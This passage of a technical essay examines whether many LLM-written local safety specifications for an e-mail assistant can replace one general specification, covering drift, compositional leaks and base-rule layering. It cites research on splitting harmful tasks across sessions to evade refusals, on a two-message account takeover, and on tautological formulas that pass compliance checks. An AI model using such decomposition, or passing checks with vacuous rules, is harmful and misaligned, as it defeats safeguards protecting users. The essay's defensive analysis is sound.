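Reading all 1,000 local specifications takes 100 hours at six minutes each. Reading only the 205 that the checker rejected takes about 20 hours, but this recovers good specifications and finds none of the 12 bad ones that the checker accepted. A random sample of 100 accepted specifications would contain one or two bad ones on average, so sampling is a reasonable way to estimate the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. Asking for verdicts on examples also scales poorly, since 1,000 formulas would need 16,000 verdicts if each needed about 16, as in Roy and Huang's experiments.

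Reviewers with enough time may still misjudge a specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to review specifications for robots playing capture the flag. For each one, participants had to say whether it was valid, meaning every plan that met it would win the game, whether it allowed a loss, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who called every one valid would have scored about 50%.

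The participants also tended to approve specifications. They usually recognized valid ones but were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Replacing the symbols with English words or showing the specification as a decision tree made no significant difference.

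This is compatible with Ye and Yin's results because the tasks were different. Ye and Yin's users only had to notice whether a sentence matched what they wanted, while participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues had to work out everything that a specification would allow. Safety review requires both, since a user may correctly recognize "mail may go only to addresses at my company" as the rule they asked for without noticing that it lets the assistant email their supervisor about a job interview.

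People could save time by reviewing specifications in groups. If 800 of the 1,000 are about deliveries and have the same form, a reviewer can examine that form once, and software can check that each specification fits it. But the reviewer would then be approving a general specification with parameters. The other 200 would still need individual review, and they cover the unusual situations, where people most want a new specification and reviewers have the least experience.

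## Does the meaning survive repeated rewriting?

The text of a general specification stays the same until somebody edits it. A translator may write hundreds of local specifications from one safety intention, and the meaning can change each time. A user who approves an address rule on Friday may not notice that it is looser than the one they approved on Monday.

### Four kinds of specification drift

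| What varies | Example | When it is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the intention | The user writes "don't give out my address" one day and "keep my address private" the next | The formulas differ in meaning |
| Only the run | The translator reads the same sentence twice and includes an expiry date once | The formulas differ in meaning |
| The number of rewritings | The translator adapts Monday's formula on Tuesday and Tuesday's on Wednesday, and loses the expiry date on the way | The formula loses something the user still wants |
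| The model or the user's wishes | The provider updates the translator, or the user changes jobs | The meaning changes with the model, or fails to change with the user |

Formulas that look different can mean the same thing, as $\neg(a\wedge b)$ and $\neg a\vee\neg b$ do. Mensfelt and colleagues therefore allow a translator to produce different formulas on different runs, as long as each one has the same meaning as the input. If two formulas for the same intention and situation differ in meaning, either at least one is unfaithful or the intention was ambiguous.

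A specification can also change too little. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes this problem in research software, where a language model keeps improving code for the original specification even after the work has shown that the specification should change.

### Telling adaptation from drift

Local specifications are supposed to differ between situations, so a difference between two of them doesn't by itself show that meaning was lost. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tests whether a translation keeps its meaning when the input is reworded and changes accordingly when the input's content changes.

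Researchers reworded 744 mathematical problems and their proofs in four ways, and separately made 2,637 small edits. In a proof that starts from $2x+3=17$, an edit might change the step $2x=14$ to $2x=16$. The new step is wrong, but a faithful translation would keep the 16. The accuracy of all seven models varied with the wording, and they often restored the original step instead of following the edit. Four of the models were specialized theorem provers, which may be especially likely to repair a proof, but the other three included Gemini 3.1 Pro.

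For the e-mail assistant, replacing "courier" with "delivery driver" should not change the rule's meaning, but replacing the delivery with a product-support request should change the verdict on sending the address. A case here means a message together with its circumstances. If two specifications give different verdicts on the same case, and the user's wishes haven't changed, the meaning has drifted. If the verdicts differ because the circumstances differ, that may be adaptation. Somebody still has to decide which circumstances matter, because this test doesn't determine that.

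### The same intention in different words

*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2026; posted November 2025) tested how much wording matters when models translate mathematics into formal languages. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote new English versions of the theorems in MiniF2F and ProofNet. Both models then translated the original and new versions into Isabelle for MiniF2F and Lean for ProofNet. Each cell below gives the percentage of first attempts that compiled, and the BLEU score, which measures text overlap with a reference formula on a scale from 0 to 100.

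| Translator and benchmark | Original wording | GPT-4o-mini's wording | Claude's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MiniF2F | 12.3% / 4.8 | 20.9% / 8.3 | 13.9% / 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofNet | 9.7% / 10.1 | 7.3% / 15.1 | 7.0% / 15.4 |
| Claude, MiniF2F | 10.7% / 6.4 | 12.7% / 13.9 | 8.2% / 10.3 |
| Claude, ProofNet | 37.5% / 20.6 | 45.3% / 27.0 | 47.2% / 29.3 |

Wording clearly affected whether the output compiled. Even with ten attempts, Claude's success rate on MiniF2F ranged from 53% to 71%, depending on the wording.

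The experiment provides much less evidence about meaning. BLEU counts shared strings of text, so it gives a low score to $x<y$ and $y>x$, which are equivalent, but barely lowers the score when a "not" is deleted. The models also wrote the new versions from the formal statements rather than the original English, so those versions may have followed the structure of the formulas more closely. That would explain why they often raised the scores.

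Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, reworded theorems with fixed rules, such as replacing "if ... then" with "whenever", and tested seven models. Only 19% to 56% of the pairs of outputs counted as equivalent, but most of the failures were outputs that didn't compile. When both outputs compiled, they nearly always meant the same thing. These percentages are hard to reconcile, because a pair could count as equivalent only if both outputs compiled, and for the four larger models this happened in just 7% to 21% of pairs. Still, the finding that most failures were failures to compile is good news for local specifications, because the translator can easily detect a formula that doesn't compile and try again.

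Meaning can change more easily when requirements are written in ordinary English. Andresel and colleagues gave their tool, which ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, several wordings of one rule. It translated "requests are not granted" correctly, but it translated "no request shall be granted" as a formula under which nobody ever makes a request. In another test, it translated "every message is eventually delivered" correctly but translated "no message is left undelivered" as a claim that delivery is true at every moment. These tests used a handful of sentences and a small model, so they show what can go wrong but not how often a current model would make such errors.

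### The same words on different runs

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each. For each requirement, they measured the share of pairs of runs that produced formulas with the same structure. If three runs agree on one formula and two on another, 4 of the 10 pairs match and the score is 0.4. Average scores ranged from 0.37 for GPT-5.2 to 0.67 for Gemini 3 Pro.

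GPT-5.2 was also the most accurate model on the first attempt, at 83%. In several cases its formulas differed in structure but meant the same thing, so a low score partly reflects harmless differences in structure.

Translations can also agree with each other and still be wrong. One requirement allowed a manual override unless either of two conditions held. Only 17% of the translations were correct, and several models made the same kind of mistake. They wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This formula doesn't restrict the override when either condition holds, which is when the requirement forbids it. Running the translator again would often produce the same error.

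*Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman, 2025) offers a way to separate these possibilities. The translator runs many times on the same text, and a solver clusters the formulas that have the same meaning. The distribution is "concentrated" if the largest cluster contains at least half of the outputs, and "aligned" if that cluster is the correct one.

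They tried this on descriptions of 62 small Dafny programs, running Gemini 1.5 Flash 30 times on each:

| | Largest cluster has at least half | Largest cluster has less than half |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster is correct | 46 | 3 |
| Largest cluster is wrong | 6 | 7 |

Baldonado and colleagues worry most about the six programs for which the model converged on a wrong meaning, because a check that relies on agreement would accept those meanings. One of these programs should find the first place where an item appears in a list, but the largest cluster left out "first", so any place where the item appears would satisfy it.

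The model had expressed the missing condition correctly in another context, so the researchers suspected that it struggled to extract and formalize everything at once. They rewrote the descriptions to separately list what must hold before the program runs and what must hold afterwards. The number of programs with a correct majority meaning rose from 46 to 57, and the number with a wrong one fell from six to two. Accepting every concentrated result would have been wrong for 6 of 52 programs before the change and 2 of 59 afterwards. The researchers present the study as an illustration and don't claim that it generalizes.

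Making the same model's output almost deterministic doesn't solve the problem. It then gave 47 correct answers, but for some of those programs its repeated runs had disagreed or had most often given a wrong meaning, which a single stable answer doesn't show.

Without a reference formula, only concentration can be measured, not alignment. Several clusters may also mean that the request is ambiguous, not that the translator is poor. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes an earlier method that treats a request as ambiguous whenever the programs written from it fall into more than one cluster. With 30 runs, a single mistake would be enough for this method to treat the request as ambiguous. It would be more sensible for the e-mail assistant to ask the user only when two meanings are both common, for instance when 18 rules let the courier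 keep the address until delivery and 12 let the courier keep it indefinitely.

### Chains of rewriting

Let $B$ translate a formula into English and $F$ translate it back. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) counts a model as maintaining truth only if

$$(F\circ B)^n(y)\equiv y$$

for every formula $y$ and every number of rounds $n$. A round-trip check covers only $n=1$.

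Some models badly distort a text's meaning over many rounds of rewriting. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had to pay a $50,000 fine. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion. With Llama, news articles lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions and less randomness slowed the loss.

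*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 larger and newer models on documents from 52 professional fields. Each model had to make an edit and then undo it, such as splitting a ledger into one file per expense type and then merging the files. A perfect model would restore the original document. The scores below show how similar the result was to the original, out of 100.

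| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The damage slowed but didn't stop. If every pair of steps had done as much proportional damage as the first pair, GPT-5.4 would have scored about 56 after 20 steps. In a longer test, its score fell to 59 after 100 steps.

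About 80% of the damage came from occasional rounds in which the score fell by at least 10 points, while other rounds were almost perfect. A local specification might therefore keep its meaning through many rewritings and then lose a whole condition at once. A sudden loss is easier to catch than a gradual one, provided that somebody checks every rewriting.

Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Formal specifications resemble code more than recipes or ledgers, so they may survive rewriting better than the averages suggest. However, models have presumably seen much more Python than temporal logic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little checking between steps, and says that verification and specialized tools can reduce the damage.

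A strong model can also pass information along with hardly any loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), a model received a brief containing 12 facts, restated it, and passed it on, six times in all. The strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every format, and all of them when instructed to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exactly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%. Zeng suggests that the large losses in other studies arise when models have to transform the content instead of just restating it. Adapting a rule to a new situation is a transformation, so Zeng's result applies better to passing on the safety intention than to rewriting the formula.

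### When the model or the user changes

Providers regularly replace their models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a model update can change a product's behaviour even when the product's own code stays the same, and recommends repeating tests over time. After an update, a translator could turn the same sentence about private information into a looser rule than before.

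Users also change their minds, and then the specification should change. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a benchmark in which simulated users withdraw or replace parts of a request. Agents did worse than in conversations of similar length without such changes. They often correctly dropped a withdrawn goal, but in tool-calling tasks, a common mistake was putting a replacement value in the wrong field. A translator could similarly recognize the user's new address but enter it as the destination for a parcel meant for someone else.

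### Going back to the original intention

The simplest remedy for chain drift is to write each specification from the original intention and never from the previous formula. Suppose a rewriting preserves the meaning 98% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step repairs them. In a chain of 50 specifications, the last is still faithful with probability

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

and on average about 19 of the 50 are unfaithful. If the translator starts from the original each time, the expected number is one.

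Zeng's experiment supports the assumption that errors persist. Halfway through a chain, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one, and nothing else in the message could have revealed the mistake. The weak model carried the wrong name to the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

The original intention also has to survive. Agents that work for hours periodically summarize their own history to save space. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that these summaries keep what the agent can reread from disk but drop some of the rules it can't reread. *Governance Decay* (2026) finds that safety constraints can disappear in the same way and proposes pinning them so that summarizing can't remove them. The assistant should therefore store the user's exact words outside the conversation.

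Starting afresh doesn't resolve ambiguous wording or reduce variation between runs. It also discards any corrections that aren't part of the stored intention. If the user told the assistant on Monday that couriers mustn't keep the address, the stored intention has to include that correction so that Tuesday's translation can use it.

### Keeping a fixed vocabulary

Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often invented awkward terms. Some defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" separately instead of negating one of them. Unless someone specifies that one negates the other, a solver treats the two as unrelated, so both could be true at once. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model its terms in advance, though this means extra work for the developer. A shared vocabulary also lets a solver compare rules written on different days.

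Results from Zeng's weak model provide some evidence for fixed slots. With six fixed headings, the model lost 4.7 percentage points between the first restatement and the last, compared with 21.8 in free prose. But it had already lost a fifth of the facts when it first fitted the brief into the headings. A fixed vocabulary can slow drift and still leave out something important from the start. A rule's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. If a classifier decides what counts as "private", updating the classifier changes every rule that uses the term.

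### Storing decided cases

An organization or user can also keep a list of decided cases and reject any new specification that gets one wrong. Suppose the e-mail assistant has three:

| Case | Recipient | Information | Purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Courier company | Postal address | Delivering a parcel | Allow |
| B | Supervisor | Job interview | Requesting time off | Block |
| C | Courier company | Postal address | Answering a product-support request | Block |

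The user is now taking a day off for another interview while a parcel is on its way. The translator writes a rule for all of that day's mail. It applies to each piece of information of type $t$ that the assistant sends to recipient $r$ for purpose $u$:

$$\mathrm{send}(r,t,u)\rightarrow(\mathrm{courier}(r)\wedge t=\mathrm{address})\vee(\mathrm{supervisor}(r)\wedge t=\mathrm{absence})$$

The rule allows A, as it should. It blocks B, because it lets the supervisor learn about the absence but not the interview. It fails C, because it lets the courier company have the address for any purpose. The software rejects the rule and shows the translator the failed case. The translator adds $u=\mathrm{delivery}$ to the part about couriers, and the new rule passes all three cases.

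Each stored case includes its purpose, but a model may have to infer the purpose of new mail. The repaired rule can therefore pass the test on the stored cases and then fail on new mail.

The rule also blocks a message telling the user's sister about the parcel, and no stored case reveals this. A larger collection of cases would help. If a rule is wrong for 1% of messages, it will pass three randomly chosen cases 97% of the time, but it will pass 300 only about 5% of the time. Real collections aren't random, though, and probably contain few unusual situations. Passing is even weaker evidence if the translator has seen the cases, so it would be wise to keep some hidden from it for testing.

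Not every case is relevant to every specification. A rule for a single task, such as requesting time off, may reasonably forbid all mail to couriers, so failing case A would not be a fault in that rule. Developers can avoid this problem by testing each rule only on cases from the situation it was written for. To test the translator, such as after an update, they can have it write a new rule for each stored situation and then check the new rules' verdicts.

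Stored cases also go out of date. Once the user has accepted the new job and resigned, it's fine for the supervisor to know about the interview, but a new rule that allows the message will fail case B. The software can't determine whether the rule has drifted or the user's wishes have changed, so it has to ask the user and then either reject the rule or update the case.

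## Do many local specifications add up to one guarantee?

Even if every local specification is faithful and none of them drifts, a proof that the e-mail assistant obeys Tuesday's rule covers only Tuesday's mail, while a general specification would cover the whole year. To replace the general specification with local ones, supporters need a further argument that many small guarantees add up to one large one.

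### The order of the quantifiers

Let $\mathrm{Right}(\varphi,s)$ mean that the formula $\varphi$ is faithful to the safety intention in situation $s$. Someone who hopes for a general specification believes that

$$\exists\varphi\;\forall s:\;\mathrm{Right}(\varphi,s)$$

or in words, that there is one formula that is right for every situation. Someone who prefers local specifications needs only

$$\forall s\;\exists\varphi:\;\mathrm{Right}(\varphi,s)$$

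which means that for every situation there is a right formula. The second claim is much weaker, just as "every door has a key" is weaker than "one key opens every door". It is so weak that it's hard to deny, at least where the user has a definite intention. If the assistant could send only finitely many messages in some situation, a list of the acceptable ones would be a right formula for it.

But the assistant can't obey a formula that merely exists. It needs a translator $T$ that finds the right one each time:

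$$\forall s:\;\mathrm{Right}(T(s),s)$$

People choose the translator $T$ before they know the situation, so they still rely on one thing to be right everywhere, though it is now a program instead of a formula. The rule "in situation $s$, obey $T(s)$" is itself a general specification, and it is right in every situation exactly when the translator is.

So the proposal mostly moves the need for generality to the translator. People can check each concrete rule as it comes, but nobody can prove in advance that the translator is right. A proof would need a formal definition of $\mathrm{Right}(\varphi,s)$, and that definition would already be a general specification.

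The evidence for a translator therefore has to come from tests, and these treat each situation separately.

### Two permitted messages

Writing a separate specification for each situation can fail even if the translator gets each one right. Suppose that on Monday a man who claims to work in technical support asks which account is having trouble. The user tells the assistant to answer, and the local specification lets it send the username. On Wednesday the man asks for the number in an e-mail that has just arrived, which is a recovery code, and a new local specification lets the assistant send it. Neither item is useful to him alone, but with both he can reset the password and take over the account.

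Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a simple way to describe this. Let $\mathrm{cl}(X)$ be everything that somebody can obtain from the set of items $X$. With $u$ for the username, $c$ for the code and $f$ for the forbidden access,

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u\})=\{u\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{c\})=\{c\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u,c\})=\{u,c,f\}$$

The first two sets are each safe, but their union isn't. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that software engineers have long known of features that work separately but clash when combined.

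It is less clear how often such combinations are dangerous. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reports a scan of 211,575 pairs of "skills", packages that give an AI agent new abilities. Each skill was safe alone under a fixed policy, but the scanner flagged 22% of the pairs, for instance because one skill could read files and the other could send data out. When people audited a sample of the flags, they judged only about 18% valid, so very roughly 4% of all the pairs were a real problem. Somebody who installs 20 skills has 190 pairs, and at that rate about eight of them would be a real problem.

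A stricter privacy rule for each message doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the secret $S$ is a single bit, such as whether the user is pregnant. The first message contains a random bit $R$, and the second contains $S\oplus R$, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If $I$ measures how much the recipient learns about $S$, in bits, and $S$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then

$$I(R;S)=0,\qquad I(S\oplus R;S)=0,\qquad I(R,\,S\oplus R;\,S)=1$$

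The two messages together reveal everything, even though neither reveals anything alone. Real messages are rarely this neat, but *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also finds that when agents pass results along a chain, limiting what each agent leaks doesn't hold the whole chain to the same limit. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) gives a more ordinary example, in which one agent knows which customer has which ID number and another knows which ID number bought which product, so combining what they know reveals what each customer bought.

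An assistant can also combine pieces of information that reveal a secret only when put together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. They wrote 288 such artificial histories, in which no single session reveals the secret. They gave an agent an ordinary task that didn't require the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts.

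The agent used a small Qwen model with one of six memory systems. It stated the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it could see the full history. A stronger model might reveal the secret less often. But Yang and colleagues point out that nobody can recognize the risk when the agent stores each record, because the records that will make it sensitive don't exist yet. This holds for any model. Similarly, someone who approves Monday's local specification can't recognize a risk that depends on specifications not yet written.

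An attacker can also split a request on purpose. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when they saw each task whole. When the researchers divided the same tasks into harmless-looking parts and used a separate session for each, the refusal rate fell to between 6% and 17%.

In the username example, a ban on sending recovery codes would be enough, because a code is easy to recognize and there is seldom a good reason to send one. The counselling example has no single item to ban, so the assistant would need a rule about everything it has sent or stored so far, and a rule like that can't belong to any one task. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, finds that controls on single steps address this kind of disclosure less than any other kind.

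### Switching between stable systems

Control engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. A controller often switches between several modes, and each mode can be stable while the switching isn't. Take two systems that move a point $x$ in the plane according to $\dot x=A_1x$ and $\dot x=A_2x$, with

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\-100&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&100\\-10&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

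Under either system alone, the point spirals towards the origin and ends each full turn about 18% closer. But the spirals are long and thin, so in a quarter turn the first system can carry the point about three times as far out before bringing it back. If the controller switches to the second system just before the point starts to come back, the second carries it out by another factor of three. If the controller keeps switching this way every quarter turn, the point ends a full turn about 82 times as far from the origin as when it started.

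*Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014) gives the two usual ways to prevent this. One is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of distance from the target that shrinks under every system. If there is one, the controller may switch whenever it likes. The other is to make the controller stay in each stable system long enough, so that the temporary growth dies away before the next switch. If a system can multiply the distance by at most $k$ before it decays at rate $\lambda$, a stay longer than

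$$\tau=\frac{\ln k}{\lambda}$$

is sufficient. Here $k=\sqrt{10}$ and $\lambda=1$, so $\tau$ is about 1.15 units of time, or nearly six turns. An occasional quick switch does no harm if the average stay is long enough and the systems' separate distance measures are compatible, a condition that *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) discusses.

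This is only an analogy, because e-mail doesn't follow differential equations, but both remedies have counterparts in e-mail. If a recovery code expires after ten minutes and the assistant waits an hour to send it, the man from technical support gains nothing. Waiting works much less well for most private information, because people who learn about a counselling appointment will still remember it days later.

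Local specifications would add up to one guarantee if they all had to respect the same measure, such as everything each recipient could work out from all the mail so far. This measure is the counterpart of a common Lyapunov function. Because it has to be the same for every task, it would be a general specification, though it would cover much less than the whole safety intention.

### Contracts between tasks

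Engineers who build large systems out of separately designed parts often use assume-guarantee contracts. A contract consists of an assumption $A$ about a part's surroundings and a guarantee $G$ about the part itself. If $[\![M]\!]$ is the set of behaviours of the part $M$, then $M$ fulfils the contract when

$$[\![M]\!]\subseteq G\cup\overline{A}$$

so every behaviour must either satisfy the guarantee or occur in surroundings that break the assumption. If one part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption, engineers can join the two without examining their insides again.

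*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this to AI agents. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and guarantees that the agent gives refunds only within the authorized limit. The paper's program, ContrAgent, monitors the agent's tool calls and blocks any that would irreparably break an assumption or a guarantee.

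For the e-mail assistant, Wednesday's contract could guarantee that the assistant sends nothing except the number, and assume that the recipient doesn't have the username. He received the username on Monday, so the assumption fails and the assistant stops. Stopping is important because, by the formula above, once the assumption has failed the assistant fulfils the contract whatever it does.

This is a good answer to the two-message problem, but it works only if the translator writes every contract in the same fixed vocabulary. Monday's contract has to record the disclosure in the same terms that Wednesday's uses to check for it. ContrAgent does build all its contracts from a fixed vocabulary. Xiao and colleagues describe ContrAgent as only a first step towards combining contracts for agents, although it can already check a collection of them for conflicts.

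Somebody also has to think of the assumption. A translator that has read Monday's mail might well identify the danger of combining a username with a recovery code, but it is less likely to write an assumption about a directory entry that the user won't see until next month.

Matching assumptions to guarantees was hard for the models of 2024 and 2025. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested them on programs of two to five connected functions. The models had to write specifications that let a verifier prove the whole program correct. On earlier tests with single functions, such models had succeeded more than 58% of the time. When each function fed the next, the best model succeeded on 2% of programs, even with eight attempts at each.

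In a typical failure, one function's guarantee was slightly too weak for the next function. For example, one function guarantees a result of at least zero, but the next divides by that result and so requires it to be greater than zero. Both specifications look reasonable, but the proof fails. In the first version of their study, Xu and colleagues attributed 39% of failures to fragile specifications like these.

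Newer models are much better at writing local specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced verifiable specifications for 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs. That experiment didn't test long chains of functions, but the Fermat project suggests that AI can now manage very large numbers of interfaces. However, the Fermat project relied on Lean, which rejects a proof if two pieces don't fit together, and the e-mail assistant has no similar check to reject two privacy rules that both omit usernames.

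### One large error or many small ones

General and local specifications also fail in different patterns. Suppose one general specification covers 100 situations and has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case it fails in all of them. Now suppose each situation has its own local specification, with an independent 1% chance of failing.

| | One general specification | 100 local specifications |
|---|---|---|
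| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1% | 63% |
| Chance of three or more | 1% | 8% |
| Chance of five or more | 1% | 0.3% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1% | Practically none |

The 63% comes from $1-0.99^{100}$. Which column is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If one failure is a catastrophe, as when a DNA synthesizer makes a dangerous virus, the local specifications are 63 times as likely to cause it. The general specification is worse if a few failures are tolerable but failure everywhere is not. For example, a few misdirected e-mails are embarrassing, but an error that exposes every user's medical mail could ruin a company. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is 100 for the general specification and about 2 for the local ones.

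If people notice the first failure of a general specification and correct it, they prevent the same failure in later situations. Correcting one local specification doesn't fix the others. However, an attacker who finds a gap in a general specification can exploit it wherever that specification is used, while a gap in a local specification lasts only until the task ends.

The comparison is too favorable to both approaches. Local errors won't be independent when one translator writes all the rules, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose half of the 1% chance of error comes from a misunderstanding that affects every rule, and half from separate slips. The expected number of failures is still about one, but there is now a 40% chance of at least one failure and a 0.5% chance that every rule fails. For the general specification, a 1% chance of error is believable if the rule is "never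 send a password", but a complete formula about privacy would almost certainly be wrong somewhere, as the contacts formula was.

### Local specifications inside base rules

The most promising arrangement uses both kinds, with the translator writing each local specification inside a few fixed base rules. Let $B$ be the set of histories that the base rules allow, and let $h$ be everything the assistant has done so far. Before each task, a program checks that

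$$h\beta\in B\quad\text{for every continuation }\beta\text{ that }T(s)\text{ allows}$$

If the check succeeds before every task and the assistant obeys each local specification, the assistant never breaks a base rule. The first task keeps the history inside $B$, the second starts from there and keeps it inside $B$, and so on. The local guarantees therefore add up to one guarantee, which holds even if the translator makes careless or serious mistakes.

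Including $h$ is essential. For example, a base rule might forbid giving any recipient both a username and a recovery code for the same account. Wednesday's local specification would then fail only when the program also checks Monday's message.

Two layers also make errors less likely to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in $n$ times, both fail together at most once in $n^2$ times. In the example with 100 situations, a harm that both layers should prevent gets through only if the base rules are wrong (a 1% chance) and at least one local specification is also wrong (a 63% chance). If these errors are independent, the chance of both is about 0.6%, lower than for either layer alone. The chance would be higher if the translator and the people who wrote the base rules shared a blind spot, which is possible.

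The calculation also applies only to harms that the base rules cover. If the rules cover half of the ways a local specification can go wrong, the other half still leaves a 39% chance of at least one failure in 100 situations.

### AutoSafeLTL

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, built a tool, AutoSafeLTL, that does part of this for driving instructions. It works as follows:

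1. A language model translates the instruction into a formula $\varphi$ in linear temporal logic.
2. A second model replaces the formula's terms with the closest terms in the base rules, so that "go straight 500 m" and "straight 500 m" count as the same thing. A program checks the syntax.
3. Software turns $\varphi$ and each base rule $\psi_i$ into automata, simple machines that accept exactly the sequences of events that satisfy a formula. It then looks for a sequence that $\varphi$ allows and a base rule forbids.
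4. If it finds one, a third model explains this counterexample, and the first model revises the formula. The process repeats until the software finds no more.

If $L(\varphi)$ is the set of sequences that satisfy $\varphi$, the tool accepts the formula only when

$$L(\varphi)\subseteq L(\psi_1)\cap\dots\cap L(\psi_n)$$

In the first version of the study, Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) used GPT-4 to turn 50 driving instructions into formulas, which had to comply with one base rule. Only one of the 50 initial formulas did. After repair, the tool returned formulas for 36 of the instructions, and all 36 complied. It returned none for the other 14, partly because the researchers stopped after 25 rounds and partly because the software sometimes crashed. For some instructions, a compliant formula may not have existed.

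The later version used 300 instructions and a small Llama model that the researchers trained for the task, with GPT-4 in the two supporting roles. At first, 98% of the formulas broke the rules. After an average of 4.3 rounds of repair, the violation rate was again 0%.

That figure was bound to be zero, because the tool never returns a formula that fails the check. The figure measures whether formulas conform to the base rules, and a formula can conform without being faithful. A formula that no sequence of events can satisfy conforms to every base rule. If an e-mail assistant's base rules only forbid things, the formula "send no mail" also conforms to all of them.

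The main example in the study shows how meaning can get lost. The driver should go straight for 200 metres, turn right onto Maple Street, and later turn left onto Oak Street. The repaired formula deals with the first 200 metres like this:

$$F(\text{straight\_200m})\vee G(\neg\,\text{straight\_200m})$$

$F$ means "at some time" and $G$ means "always", so the car must either drive the 200 metres at some time or never drive them. Every car does one or the other, so the formula no longer enforces the instruction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they put compliance ahead of exact meaning. They tested the translating model on 1,000 instructions after each of three stages of training. The share of formulas that kept the instruction's main goals fell from 94.7% to 91.1% as the training put more weight on compliance.

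There is a much simpler way to get a violation rate of zero. A program can join the base rules to the translator's formula with "and":

$$\varphi'=\varphi\wedge\psi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\psi_n$$

Whatever $\varphi$ is, $\varphi'$ allows nothing that the base rules forbid. The program then only has to check that $\varphi'$ can be satisfied. If it can't, the instruction conflicts with the rules, and the assistant can ask the user what to do. AutoSafeLTL's repairs may produce a better plan in such cases, but they can also change the instruction without the user noticing. In either method, enforcing the base rules is easier than checking that the local specification is faithful, which still requires a person or a judge.

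### Who writes the base rules?

AutoSafeLTL takes its base rules as given. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that someone has already defined safety, and they leave formalizing rules for other settings outside the scope of their work.

The study's base rule shows why this matters. In English, it ends by allowing the car either to reach its destination or to drive on indefinitely. But the formula in the study's first version requires a car that follows the prescribed pattern of turns to be finishing a one-kilometre stretch and arriving at its destination at every moment, which no real car can do. The repaired formula also allows a car that never moves, which the first version's base formula forbids, so the two formulas as printed fail the inclusion check. The software may have compared slightly different ones. The study's later version prints a more sensible formula for the base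 rule, under which the car must arrive whenever it has driven a kilometre straight, but this still isn't what the English rule requires.

A mistake in a base rule affects every situation, but the public deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend is realistic for a dozen lasting rules about an assistant that millions of people use. For e-mail, legislators could write some of the rules, the provider could add others about passwords and recovery codes, and each user could add a few personal ones, such as a ban on telling their supervisor about job interviews. Colleagues whose medical news is in the inbox also have interests to protect, and only legislators or the provider are likely to write rules that do so.

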